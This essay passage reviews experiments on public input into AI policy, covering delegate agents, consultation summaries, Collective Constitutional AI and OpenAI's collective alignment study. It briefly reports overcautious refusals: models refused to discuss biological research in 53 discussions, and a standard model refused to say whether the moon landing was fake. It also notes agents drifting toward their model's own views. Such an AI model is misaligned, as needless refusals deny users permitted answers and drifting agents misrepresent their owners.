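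Before involving any humans, Anthis and colleagues tested their system on 368 invented Americans. They matched the personas' basic traits to US statistics and had a language model write a life story for each. The system's agents then interviewed the personas and held 1,000 discussions about rules for AI swarms (large groups of AI agents working together).

Every discussion among the agents ended in agreement at the earliest possible round. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required a human to approve some kinds of action. The personas found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of policies from groups they hadn't joined. Because real people are rarely this easy to please, the result suggests that simulated people are a poor test of whether a system can handle disagreement, at least when the policy can be a list of sensible-sounding rules.

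The researchers therefore switched to dividing a budget, where more money for one aim means less for another. On privacy, for instance, five agents had to share out 100% of the funding among four aims: requiring consent, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data, and giving people ownership of their data. The researchers measured influence by comparing the final budget with the one the persona had wanted:

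**similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)**

If a persona wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 100 minus 20, or 80.

The team started 6,000 of these discussions and dropped 53 because models refused to discuss biological research, leaving 5,947. The team randomly varied each agent's instructions, place in the speaking order and underlying language model. Personas got more of what they wanted when their agents wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences as numbers or spoke later. Instructions to argue more logically or to rely more on personal stories made no significant difference.

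Another 6,000 discussions, in which every agent ran on one of Google's Gemini models, gave similar results. The table shows the effect sizes for these discussions. Each of the first two figures is the average effect of one step multiplied by the full range that the researchers tested.

| Difference between agents | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
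| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 points |
| States the persona's preferred percentages | 2.5 points |
| Exaggerates those percentages | 2.1 points |
| Speaks fifth instead of first | 1.8 points |

The benefit of having an agent at all was also small. A persona's preferred budget was only 6.2 points more similar to the result of its own group than to the results of other groups. Telling an agent to write at length could therefore bring more than half as much benefit as having an agent.

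Some of this may be fair, since a person with detailed, strongly held views might reasonably want their agent to write more and give up less. But anyone can give those instructions, whether they care or not, and people who know to do so will gain at the expense of those who don't. Encouragingly, though, exaggeration worked less well than accurate numbers in the main experiment, and no better in the Gemini one.

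The choice of model also mattered. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on any of the four others, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. If people had to supply their own agents, those who could afford a better model might get more of what they wanted. An organiser could prevent this by giving everyone the same model and setting a word limit. Anthis and colleagues also suggest a fixed allowance of messages that each agent could use at any time, but have not tested it.

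### What 746 people thought of their agents

The researchers then recruited Americans through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender, race or ethnicity, and political affiliation. Of the 814 who finished, 68 failed an attention check, which left 746. Each of them tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order and on randomly chosen topics:

- In *direct discussion*, the participant debated with four AI agents playing invented people.
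- With an *agent representative*, an AI interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion.
- With a *single AI*, one model interviewed the participant, combined the answers with four mock interviews, and wrote the budget by itself.

Afterwards they rated the three from 1 to 10. They preferred speaking for themselves in direct discussion, which averaged 7.6, to having an agent represent them (6.9) or giving their views to a single AI (6.1).

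The paper's summary states that agents "recovered 68%" of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from one questionnaire, which participants filled in after each process, and the other measures of satisfaction give lower figures. Every row of the table except the first gives differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary.

| Measure | Agents above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of gap recovered |
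|---|---|---|---|
| Final comparison, in points out of 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 53% |
| Final comparison, standardised | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

"About half" is a better summary of satisfaction than 68%, because the final comparison was the only measure for which participants had seen and compared all three processes. Agents did better on fairness than on satisfaction, since the difference in fairness between having an agent and speaking in person could have been due to chance.

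Most participants agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and hadn't written anything they wouldn't have. But these judgements explained almost none of the preference for speaking in person. People apparently valued something about taking part that a more accurate agent wouldn't provide. One participant complained of having had "no agency in the discussion", and another that "my agent was steamrolled".

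People whose agents cooperated less had a stronger preference for agents over direct discussion. Owners who want a tougher agent will therefore tend to choose the behaviour that also gains influence, and if everyone does so, the discussion may become a contest between stubborn agents. Of the participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate the system.

The study is a first test in a narrow setting. Its participants were Americans who take online studies, and those who used AI more or liked it more rated all three processes higher. A sample that included people who avoid AI might have been less satisfied. Even in "direct discussion", each participant was the only human in a group of AI agents. When participants were asked to imagine a discussion with other people instead, about half preferred it and half preferred an agent. Each group had only five members,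 and nobody has yet tested the committees needed to represent millions of people.

The experiment also didn't test agents where they should be most useful. The topics required no technical training or confidential information, so participants could have spoken for themselves. Someone who couldn't follow a debate about safety tests might well prefer an agent, but would also find it harder to judge whether the agent had done a good job.

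### Arguments the owner never hears

People sometimes find out in a discussion that they were wrong. Anthis and colleagues asked participants for their own preferred budget before and after each process. The preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when people took part directly and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. At first sight, people reconsider almost as much when they delegate to an agent.

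The small difference probably understates the loss. Some of the change in both cases may have been ordinary inconsistency in answering the same question twice, which the study couldn't measure because it had no group that simply answered again after a break. The interview with the agent may also have made people think, as seems to have happened in Austin and colleagues' experiment on immigration and tariffs. The participant who felt steamrolled had evidently learned something about how the discussion went, but people who delegate to save time won't watch it.

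An agent also has no good way to decide whether to change its position when its owner is absent. For example, someone might tell their agent that AI research in biology needs tight restrictions, and another agent might then point out that the restrictions would delay a treatment for a disease that runs in the owner's family. The owner might have changed their mind, or might have had an answer ready. If the agent holds firm, it may be defending a view its owner would have dropped, and if it gives way, it concedes the point on behalf of an owner who has not been persuaded.

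The language model's tendencies will probably influence which of these happens. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which agents with different assigned political positions drifted towards the model's usual views as they debated, and a 2025 study in which groups of agents developed shared biases that none of them had individually. Agents that all run on one model could in this way reach a consensus that looks like a compromise between their owners.

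Other people also lose out, because they get the owner's experience only as an agent's summary and can't ask the owner about it. If they have all sent agents too, no one hears from anyone else directly, and everyone receives a policy whose reasons they would have to read about afterwards.

An agent could avoid some of this by stopping before a major concession and sending its owner the argument that prompted it. The owner would need a few minutes for each important decision instead of an hour for the whole discussion. The organiser could also count how often owners overrule their agents at these points, to measure how well the agents represent them on questions the interview never covered.

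## What happens to the answers: summaries, training and policy

Whether people speak for themselves or send an agent, someone has to turn their answers into something a company or government can use. Reading a million interview transcripts at five minutes each would take one person almost 42 years of full-time work. Organisers therefore have to shorten the answers drastically before anyone in charge sees them, and each method of shortening loses different information.

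### Counting categories

The simplest method is to sort the answers into categories and count them, as Claude's classifiers did with Anthropic's 80,508 interviews. The results are easy to understand and to compare between countries or years. But a count leaves out people's reasons, and rare answers vanish if the organiser publishes only the largest categories.

Suppose a million people say what they would most like to change about chatbots, and software puts each answer into one category. The ten largest categories each hold between 4% and 20% of the answers, and 95% in total. The eleventh, with 3%, comes from people who use screen readers (software that reads text aloud) and can't follow replies full of tables. A top-ten list would leave out this problem, although 30,000 people raised it, about 30 times as many as take part in a round of Global Dialogues.

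The top ten also depends on how the researcher groups the answers. Suppose the 5% category is complaints about long replies and the 4% category is complaints about vague ones. If the researcher merges them into "poor writing", the screen-reader problem moves into the top ten, though nobody has changed their answer. Listing every category with more than, say, 1,000 people would make the results depend less on such choices.

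### Grouping people by their votes

A count of what people brought up shows how many raised a problem, but not how many others would support fixing it. Polis, an online discussion platform, measures that support directly:

1. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's.
2. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement.
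3. It reduces each person's row to two numbers, using a statistical method called principal component analysis. The numbers place people on a map, with those who vote alike close together.
4. It divides the people on the map into groups.
5. It looks for statements that are typical of one group, and for statements that every group supports.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* calls broad support of this kind "group informed consensus". One way to score it is to multiply the groups' levels of agreement:

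**consensus score = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2 × …**

Suppose group A contains two-thirds of the participants and group B the rest. One statement is supported by 95% of group A and 40% of group B, and another by 72% of each. An ordinary vote favours the first statement, by 77% to 72%. The consensus score favours the second, by 0.52 to 0.38, because it gives more weight to group B's objections.

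The votes don't record why people agreed, and a statement that everyone accepts may be too vague to settle anything. The score protects a minority only if it is large and distinctive enough for the software to treat as a group. The people running the discussion also have some influence. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) examines how the platform's developers, the organisers and the participants shaped 119 Polis conversations.

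### Writing a statement that many people endorse

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator whose name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. It gives a group a written statement instead of a set of vote counts:

1. Each participant writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
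4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a draft.
5. Participants criticise that draft, and the system revises it in the same way.

Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators more than 56% of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). A written statement can keep reasons and reservations that a count would leave out. But people who sign the same statement don't necessarily believe the same things. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes "common ground" as something people accept for the purposes of the conversation, not necessarily as a deep personal belief.

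The revised statements included minority criticisms, but *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that participants' opinions were still more likely to shift towards the majority's. The voting rule offers minorities little protection because it counts how many people prefer one draft to another, not how strongly they prefer it. If three of five people slightly prefer draft A to draft B, and the other two find B acceptable but A unacceptable, A wins. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a rule that would guarantee minorities some influence and let them avoid the statements they disagree with most.

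A more basic objection is that a system designed to find agreement may hinder useful argument. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a 2025 critique by Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be structured to end in consensus. The Habermas Machine also does nothing to inform its participants, as *Democratic AI is Possible* notes, so a group can agree on a statement that is based on a mistake.

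Scale is also a problem. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediators can combine many opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. If a million people took part in groups of five, they would produce 200,000 group statements, which someone would have to summarise.

### Choosing statements in proportion

Generative social choice represents a population with a short list of statements, each standing for an equal share of the people, because no single statement can represent a population that is deeply divided. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) tried this with 100 participants and reduced their written opinions to five statements. A language model predicted how much each participant would agree with any given statement and wrote new statements to suit particular groups of participants.

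With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The list is fair if no 20 people would all prefer the same other statement to the one representing them. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), lets statements differ in length and gives each opinion space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. If 80% of people favour a rule and 20% oppose it, one sentence for each side would wrongly suggest an even split.

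This method guarantees the 30,000 screen-reader users a statement in the summary if the list is long enough. On a list of five, a group must make up a fifth of the population to be guaranteed a statement. On a list of 34, which would fit on two pages, it needs only 2.9%, and screen-reader users make up 3%.

The guarantee depends on the model predicting people's agreement correctly, and such predictions tend to be worst for people with unusual views. The method is also hard to scale up directly because the prompt for writing new statements grows with the number of participants. A million answers of 100 tokens each would need a prompt of 100 million tokens, so an organiser would have to work with samples or batches, which could miss a small group.

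### What AI summaries leave out

Many organisers will simply ask a language model to summarise the answers. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well this works. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 language models summarise them. They recruited another 4,500 people to write their own opinion and then rate a summary, partly on how well it represented that opinion. They used these ratings to train a small model, which judged the rest of the summaries.

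To test how well summaries represent minority views, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. Under the researchers' conversion, 0.08 is equivalent to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale that the human raters used.

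People can be wrong about whether their opinion is unusual, so the researchers also used software to find answers that differed in meaning from the others. These answers scored 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. For random groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone did not cause the larger gaps.

The two methods picked out almost entirely different people. Those who considered themselves a minority were often just unsure, like the participant who wanted more data before judging tariffs. The software picked out people like the participant who used AI to help brew kombucha. A summary for policymakers can reasonably leave out the kombucha brewing, but uncertainty matters more, because including only confident opinions will make the public look more decided than it is.

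These measurements are rough. The judging model's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, though the figure for the best general-purpose language model was about 0.20. The models that wrote the summaries, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are also more than a year old. Newer ones may be better at including minority views when asked to, but an organiser would have to check. Giving the models more than about 100 opinions to read did not improve their average scores.

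### Checking a summary

Beth Simone Noveck, who runs courses on public consultation for government staff, proposes five standards in *Democracy's Compression Problem*, an essay for Reboot Democracy (2026). A summary should be faithful to what people said and preserve their disagreements. Readers should be able to trace it to the evidence, and the people it represents should be able to contest it. Institutions should also clearly connect what they hear to what they decide.

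It is already practical to trace claims back to the responses they came from. Between July and October 2025, the European Commission received 4,325 responses to a consultation on its planned Digital Fairness Act, which covers issues like addictive design and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to extract claims from these responses and links each claim to its source paragraph, so an official who doubts a claim can read the original.

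Links like these help readers catch invented or distorted claims, but they don't reveal omissions, because a view missing from the summary has no link to follow. To find omissions, an organiser has to start from the answers and record which line of the summary, if any, covers each one. In the screen-reader example, this would reveal 30,000 answers with no matching line.

Letting people contest a summary is harder with a million participants. The organiser could show the draft to a random sample, plus extra people from the unmatched pile, and publish their objections. It would be better to ask them what the draft leaves out than whether it is accurate, because people in the experiment by Barari and colleagues accepted almost any category a chatbot proposed.

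### From votes to a trained model

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used votes from the public to train a language model. The experiment built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to prefer answers that fit a list of written principles, called a constitution.

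The team recruited 1,002 Americans who matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used a modified version of Polis, in which they had to vote on at least 30 statements before writing their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

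Turning these votes into a constitution involved many choices:

- *Examples.* The team started the discussion with 21 statements of its own, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution.
- *Moderation.* It removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything it considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
- *Selection.* Polis found two groups of voters. The team ranked the statements by consensus score and took the highest until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
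- *Rewording.* It merged similar statements and rewrote each as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Some of these choices affected the substance. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution could not give the model the ability to report a crime. But the statement still expressed a view about what an AI should do, which would matter for a model that could send emails.

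Huang and colleagues set the cut-off to produce a constitution of about the usual length, so that training would work normally. The cut-off was a consensus score of 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% agreement in both groups. The median score was 0.70, so somewhat under half of the statements qualified. If the researchers had matched the length of a shorter constitution, the cut-off would have excluded popular ideas.

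*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly answers this, since a statement that either group rejected could not enter the constitution. But it would not have protected a small minority. Suppose a minority of 3% of participants unanimously rejects a statement, and all of them belong to a group that makes up a third of the total. If 95% of everyone else agrees with the statement, its score is 0.82 and it goes into the constitution.

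About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of prohibiting bad behaviour. The emphasis on accessibility shows an advantage of having participants vote on statements over counting how many people raise an idea. Perhaps only a few participants thought to write about disability, but most others agreed once they saw the statement.

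The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored within half a point of each other on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less bias in all nine areas of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness. The gap was 22 points on the Elo scale (a rating system from chess), so the standard model would win about 53% of comparisons.

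The public model also gave fuller answers to some factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the scientific consensus, while the standard model refused to answer. On a survey of political opinions, however, its answers matched those of Americans in every political group less closely, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model declining more often to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and an impartial model's answers will match the public's opinions less closely.

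The experiment shows that public input can change how a model behaves, but the team had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed the constitution. Participants also did not say what the model should do when two principles conflict, such as free speech and avoiding offence. The public model was a research model, not a product, but Anthropic did include one principle from the project, on respecting disability rights, in the constitution of Claude 3, released in March 2024.

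### What OpenAI did with a thousand people's rankings

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. When OpenAI revised it in February 2025, the company reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some of the changes, but did not say which. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025), published that August, describes a later study of about the same size in much more detail.

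The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For every request, they ranked four possible answers, explained the ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer.

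OpenAI compared participants' preferences with the Model Spec, which they did not read, by having a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

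The 80% figure probably overstates how well the Model Spec alone matches people's preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5's earlier training used data on human preferences, which likely influenced how it interpreted the rules. Where the Model Spec is vague, the model may have relied on what people usually like.

OpenAI looked for possible rule changes in two ways. In the automated method, a model analysed the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read millions of people's responses, so a larger consultation would have to rely more on the automated method.

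The company then put the proposals through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) give the same account of the main outcomes:

| Subject | What OpenAI decided | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted clearer wording that allows it whatever the topic, politician or party | The old wording left room for interpretation |
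| Political content tailored to particular people | Refused, although many participants wanted more of it | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, although a large share supported it | Needs more research and product work on safeguards |

The new political wording clarified a rule OpenAI already had, and the company already intended to allow erotica for adults in principle. Tailored political content is the clearest case in which participants wanted something OpenAI opposed, and OpenAI kept its position.

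OpenAI had a reasonable argument for refusing. A participant who judges one helpful, personalised political message doesn't see what would happen if a campaign sent a different one to each of 50 million voters. The company accepts that participants had no chance to weigh such trade-offs, but this is a weakness of the study's design. OpenAI could have described the danger to them and asked again, and it didn't check the final proposals with them either.

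According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), any employee can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Members of the public can send feedback but have no vote.

### The same answers, reduced to four criteria

OpenAI returned to the study in January 2026, mostly to reuse the answers it already had. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the criteria that participants had rated or written into two public datasets. The full version has about 15 criteria, many of them conflicting, for each of 986 requests. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request that don't contradict one another.

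One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal. Among the full criteria, one participant wanted the answer to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The core version has no criterion about religion, so anyone who read only that version would not know that participants had disagreed about it. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects "dominant perspectives" among the participants.

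The full dataset has a milder bias against unusual ideas. To score an answer, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated therefore counts twice as much as one that a single person rated equally highly. Criteria that participants wrote themselves have only one rating each, because other participants never saw them.

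The team then had 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new, rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Scores from the full version put pairs of answers in the same order as the crowd 75% of the time, compared with 76% for the core version. Dropping or merging about three-quarters of the criteria therefore did not reduce agreement with the crowd's average ranking. A minority hardly affects that average, so an organiser who tested a summary this way could remove every minority view and conclude that the summary was still accurate.

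### Listening without giving up control

Critics argue that consulting people without giving them any power is just for show. Noveck warns of "performative listening", in which an institution asks for people's views but does nothing with them, and people become cynical instead of trusting it more.

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined public consultations on AI policy in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments, but only one Colombian comment came from someone answering purely as an individual. The study found that officials in all three countries seemed unresponsive even to the few people who took part. AI interviewers could get far more people to take part, but they would not make officials respond.

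Aaronson and Moreno use a scale of public participation with five levels: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. At the highest level, the organiser promises to "implement what you decide". OpenAI's study belongs around "consult" or "involve", since the company explained how the input had affected its decisions but kept the final say. Collective Constitutional AI came closer to the top, because the team trained the model on whatever passed its cut-off. This carried little risk because the team had not promised to release the result.

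Good summaries can make people feel heard without giving them influence. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested a tool that summarises residents' comments to their city council and links to the originals. After 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle used it, the share who felt their own voice was heard rose from 28% to 46%. Their belief that speakers influence the council hardly changed. A company that measured only whether participants felt heard could therefore report success without changing any decision.

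OpenAI replies that it has to weigh public input alongside safety, whether a model can judge a user's intentions, and risks that participants can't see in a single conversation. It published the data, explained why it had turned down popular proposals, and called the study an early experiment. It acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. In its 2026 account of the Model Spec, it argues that publishing the rules lets outsiders criticise them, and that public feedback has led to many changes.

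This is a good response to the charge that nothing happens with people's answers. A thousand people ranking chatbot answers for an hour or so should not be able to overrule a safety policy, and OpenAI's list of refusals is more informative than anything Aaronson and Moreno found from the three governments. It is a weaker response to the complaint about power, because OpenAI chose the requests, wrote the possible answers, interpreted the rankings and judged its own reasons for refusing. An independent panel could review those refusals without having to accept every popular request.

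Outsiders can also use public input without a company's permission. Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, wants to use the answers from Global Dialogues as the benchmark for the organisation's tests of AI models. A company could ignore a poor score, but its customers and regulators would be able to see it.
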